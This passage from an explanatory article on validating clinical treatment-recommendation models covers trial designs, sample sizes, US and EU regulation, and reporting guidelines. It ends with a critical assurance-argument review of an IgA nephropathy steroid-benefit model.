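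In a stepped trial, all hospitals start without the model and switch to it in random order. This suits hospitals that will take part only if they are promised access, but the analyst must separate the model's effect from improvements in care over time. The design is risky when the outcome is long-term survival, because every hospital may be using the model before anyone knows whether it does harm.

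All these trials need many patients, because the model's advice can help only those whose treatment it changes. Suppose it changes treatment for 20% of patients and raises their survival by 5 percentage points. Average survival then rises by only 1 percentage point, and a trial that randomises patients would need about 71,000 of them for an 80% chance of detecting that. A trial that randomises hospitals would need even more, roughly twice as many if each hospital has 100 patients and the correlation between outcomes in the same hospital is 0.01.

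In a more efficient design, each doctor records a treatment plan before seeing any advice. The researchers then randomise only the patients for whom the model's advice differs from the plan, and show the doctor the advice for half of them. If doctors always follow it, about 2,900 such patients would be enough.

| Design | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The software works and its forecasts hold under current care | Treatment choices remain confounded; doctors' reactions are unknown |
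| Randomised holdout of advice | Whether showing the advice improves outcomes at one hospital | Doctors carry the advice over to held-out patients |
| Random treatment for undecided patients | Whether A works in those patients | Says nothing about patients who received firm advice |
| Cluster trial | Whether access to the tool improves outcomes | Very large; does not validate individual predictions |
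| Stepped trial | The same, when every hospital wants access | Survival results may arrive after full adoption |

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains when advice software counts as a medical device in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance document. FDA (2026) issued the current version on 29 January to replace one from 6 January. Software for health professionals falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

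1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or sensors, or patterns such as gene sequences.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she need not rely primarily on them.

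A model that analyzes pathology slides, such as CTX, fails the first criterion and is a device. A tool for urgent decisions, such as when to add vasopressin in septic shock, fails the fourth because doctors have no time to review its reasoning. A model that ranks treatment options using age, stage and routine blood results might not be regulated as a device. Software that tells doctors to give one specific treatment would normally fail the third criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

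To satisfy the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, inputs, method, data and validation results in plain language. It also recommends that they tell the doctor about missing inputs and about groups in which nobody has tested the model. This information is useful, but a doctor cannot judge from a list of inputs whether hidden confounding produced the predicted benefit. The criterion also depends on doctors being able to review the basis for a recommendation, although FDA recognises that people over-rely on automated advice. In the antidepressant study, clinicians handled wrong advice no better when they were given an explanation for it.

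US policy is still changing. FDA withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, although the version of 29 January still refers readers to it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

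In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions is normally a medical device in class IIa or higher. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Many systems that recommend cancer treatments would plausibly fall into class III. An independent body must assess devices in all these classes, and manufacturers must supply clinical evidence and monitor their devices after sale.

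The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. Its requirements for these devices include risk management, data quality control, record-keeping, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and robustness. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the amended text before planning around either date.

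Two research guidelines cover prediction models that use regression or machine learning. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting a study's data, participants, predictors, outcome, missing values, analysis, performance and fairness. It also covers which treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. PROBAST+AI (2025) is for judging a model's quality, risk of bias and applicability. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering participants and data, predictors, outcomes and analysis.

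None of these rules or guidelines contains a specific test of a causal claim. A developer can describe the data fully, report an excellent C-index and comply with TRIPOD+AI without showing that the predicted difference between treatments is real. The TARGET statement covers causal studies but not individual advice. A European assessor may ask for a trial, but the general duty to supply clinical evidence includes no method for checking a predicted benefit that nobody can observe.

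### An assurance argument for one stated use

Developers can fill this gap with an assurance argument, a written case that a model is safe enough for one use. In it, they specify the patients, the decision, the alternatives and the outcome, then state their claim and the evidence for it. They also list the assumptions they cannot test with any records, what protects patients if those assumptions are wrong, and what result would lead the hospital to withdraw the model. The hospital should agree the withdrawal conditions before launch and name the person who can switch the model off.

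In IgA nephropathy, deposits of an antibody inflame the kidneys' filters. Steroids may slow the damage, but their side effects can be life-threatening, and randomised trials have reported conflicting results. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy* (Hölscher, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to predict which patients benefit, using clinical data, pathologists' scores and measurements that a neural network takes from biopsy slides. The paper links to the code but mentions no calculator for doctors.

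#### The data behind the steroid model

The study used 1,022 non-randomised patients from eight cohorts, 464 for development and 558 for validation. The outcome was kidney failure or the loss of at least half of kidney function within five years. It occurred in 40 patients in the development group and 49 in the validation group. The model recommends steroids for the one-third of patients with the highest predicted benefit. In validation, steroids were associated with 0.43 more years free of progression in these patients (95% interval 0.18 to 0.73) and no difference in the others (−0.3 to 0.22).

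Hölscher and colleagues were right to compare treatments within each advice group using a doubly robust method and to describe the work as exploratory. They also found good overlap. The two intervals imply a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between the groups. The c-for-benefit was 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67), though that score has the weaknesses described earlier.

The benefit of 0.43 years looks large for so little data. If events occurred evenly over five years, it would mean that steroids lowered the five-year risk by about 17 percentage points. The paper's figures imply that only 44 patients in the high-benefit third of the validation group received steroids.

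The timing of treatment could explain part of the gain. Follow-up began at biopsy, but patients counted as treated if they started steroids at any time in the following year. A patient whose kidneys failed before she could start steroids counted as untreated. If this happened about six months after biopsy to five of the 142 untreated patients in the high-benefit third, those five alone would account for about 0.15 years of the 0.43-year gain. This immortal time bias would be worst in patients whose disease progresses fastest, and low kidney function and high protein in the urine were the model's main predictors of benefit. Some of these baseline values may also have been measured after treatment began, because the study accepted measurements within a 180-day period around the biopsy.

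The sensitivity analysis is less reassuring than it appears. Hölscher and colleagues report an E-value of 1.9 for the average effect, with a risk ratio interval of 1.28 to 1.30, which is far too narrow for 49 events. They compare the E-value with the association between urine protein and treatment, a risk ratio of 1.2. But that figure is apparently per gram a day, so a patient excreting four more grams of protein a day would be about twice as likely to receive steroids. They also show that the predicted average effect shrinks when they assign treatment labels at random, but a confounded association would disappear too.

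According to the paper's abstract, following the model would reduce steroid use by 60.7%. This figure covers only the 112 validation patients who received steroids, 68 of whom the model recommended not treating. But the model also recommended steroids for 142 patients who had not received them. Following all of its recommendations would have raised the number of patients on steroids from 112 to 186, an increase of about two-thirds.

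#### The argument applied to the steroid model

| Part of the argument | Steroid model |
|---|---|
| Use | Help a kidney specialist decide at biopsy whether to start systemic steroids, in patients who meet the study's entry criteria |
| Claim | Patients advised to take steroids keep their kidney function for longer, by enough to justify the side effects; the others lose no worthwhile benefit |
| Evidence | A gain in one third of 558 non-randomised patients, with 49 events and no measurement of side effects |
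| Assumption no records can test | Given the recorded variables, doctors' choices were unrelated to how the disease would have progressed |
| Safeguards | Withhold advice when plausible hidden confounding could reverse it; show a range for the benefit beside the risk of serious infection; block use in patients the study excluded |
| Withdrawal | A trial or holdout shows faster kidney decline or more serious infections with the advice; new drugs replace the options compared; a change of slide scanner shifts the measurements |

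The evidence does not yet support using the model to decide who gets steroids. The outcome leaves out death and infection, so a fatal side effect of steroids would not count against them. For patients advised against steroids, the interval includes a benefit of 0.22 years, half the gain in the high-benefit group, so the study has not shown that these patients can safely go without them. "The top third" is also not a usable rule for a single new patient, so the developers would need a fixed threshold based on how much benefit would justify the side effects.

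The model's use is limited because the study excluded patients with very low kidney function and those who took newer drugs such as sparsentan or targeted-release steroids. A doctor who can now prescribe those drugs has treatment options that the data do not cover.

The next step would be to repeat the analysis with treatment and follow-up aligned, and then to run the model on patients from existing steroid trials if their biopsies are still available. A new trial could also test the main claim at modest cost. If a quarter of untreated high-benefit patients progress within five years and steroids lower that to 8%, a trial of about 140 randomised patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true benefit is half as large, it would need about 700. Until such results exist, the model is suitable for selecting patients for a trial but not for deciding who receives steroids.
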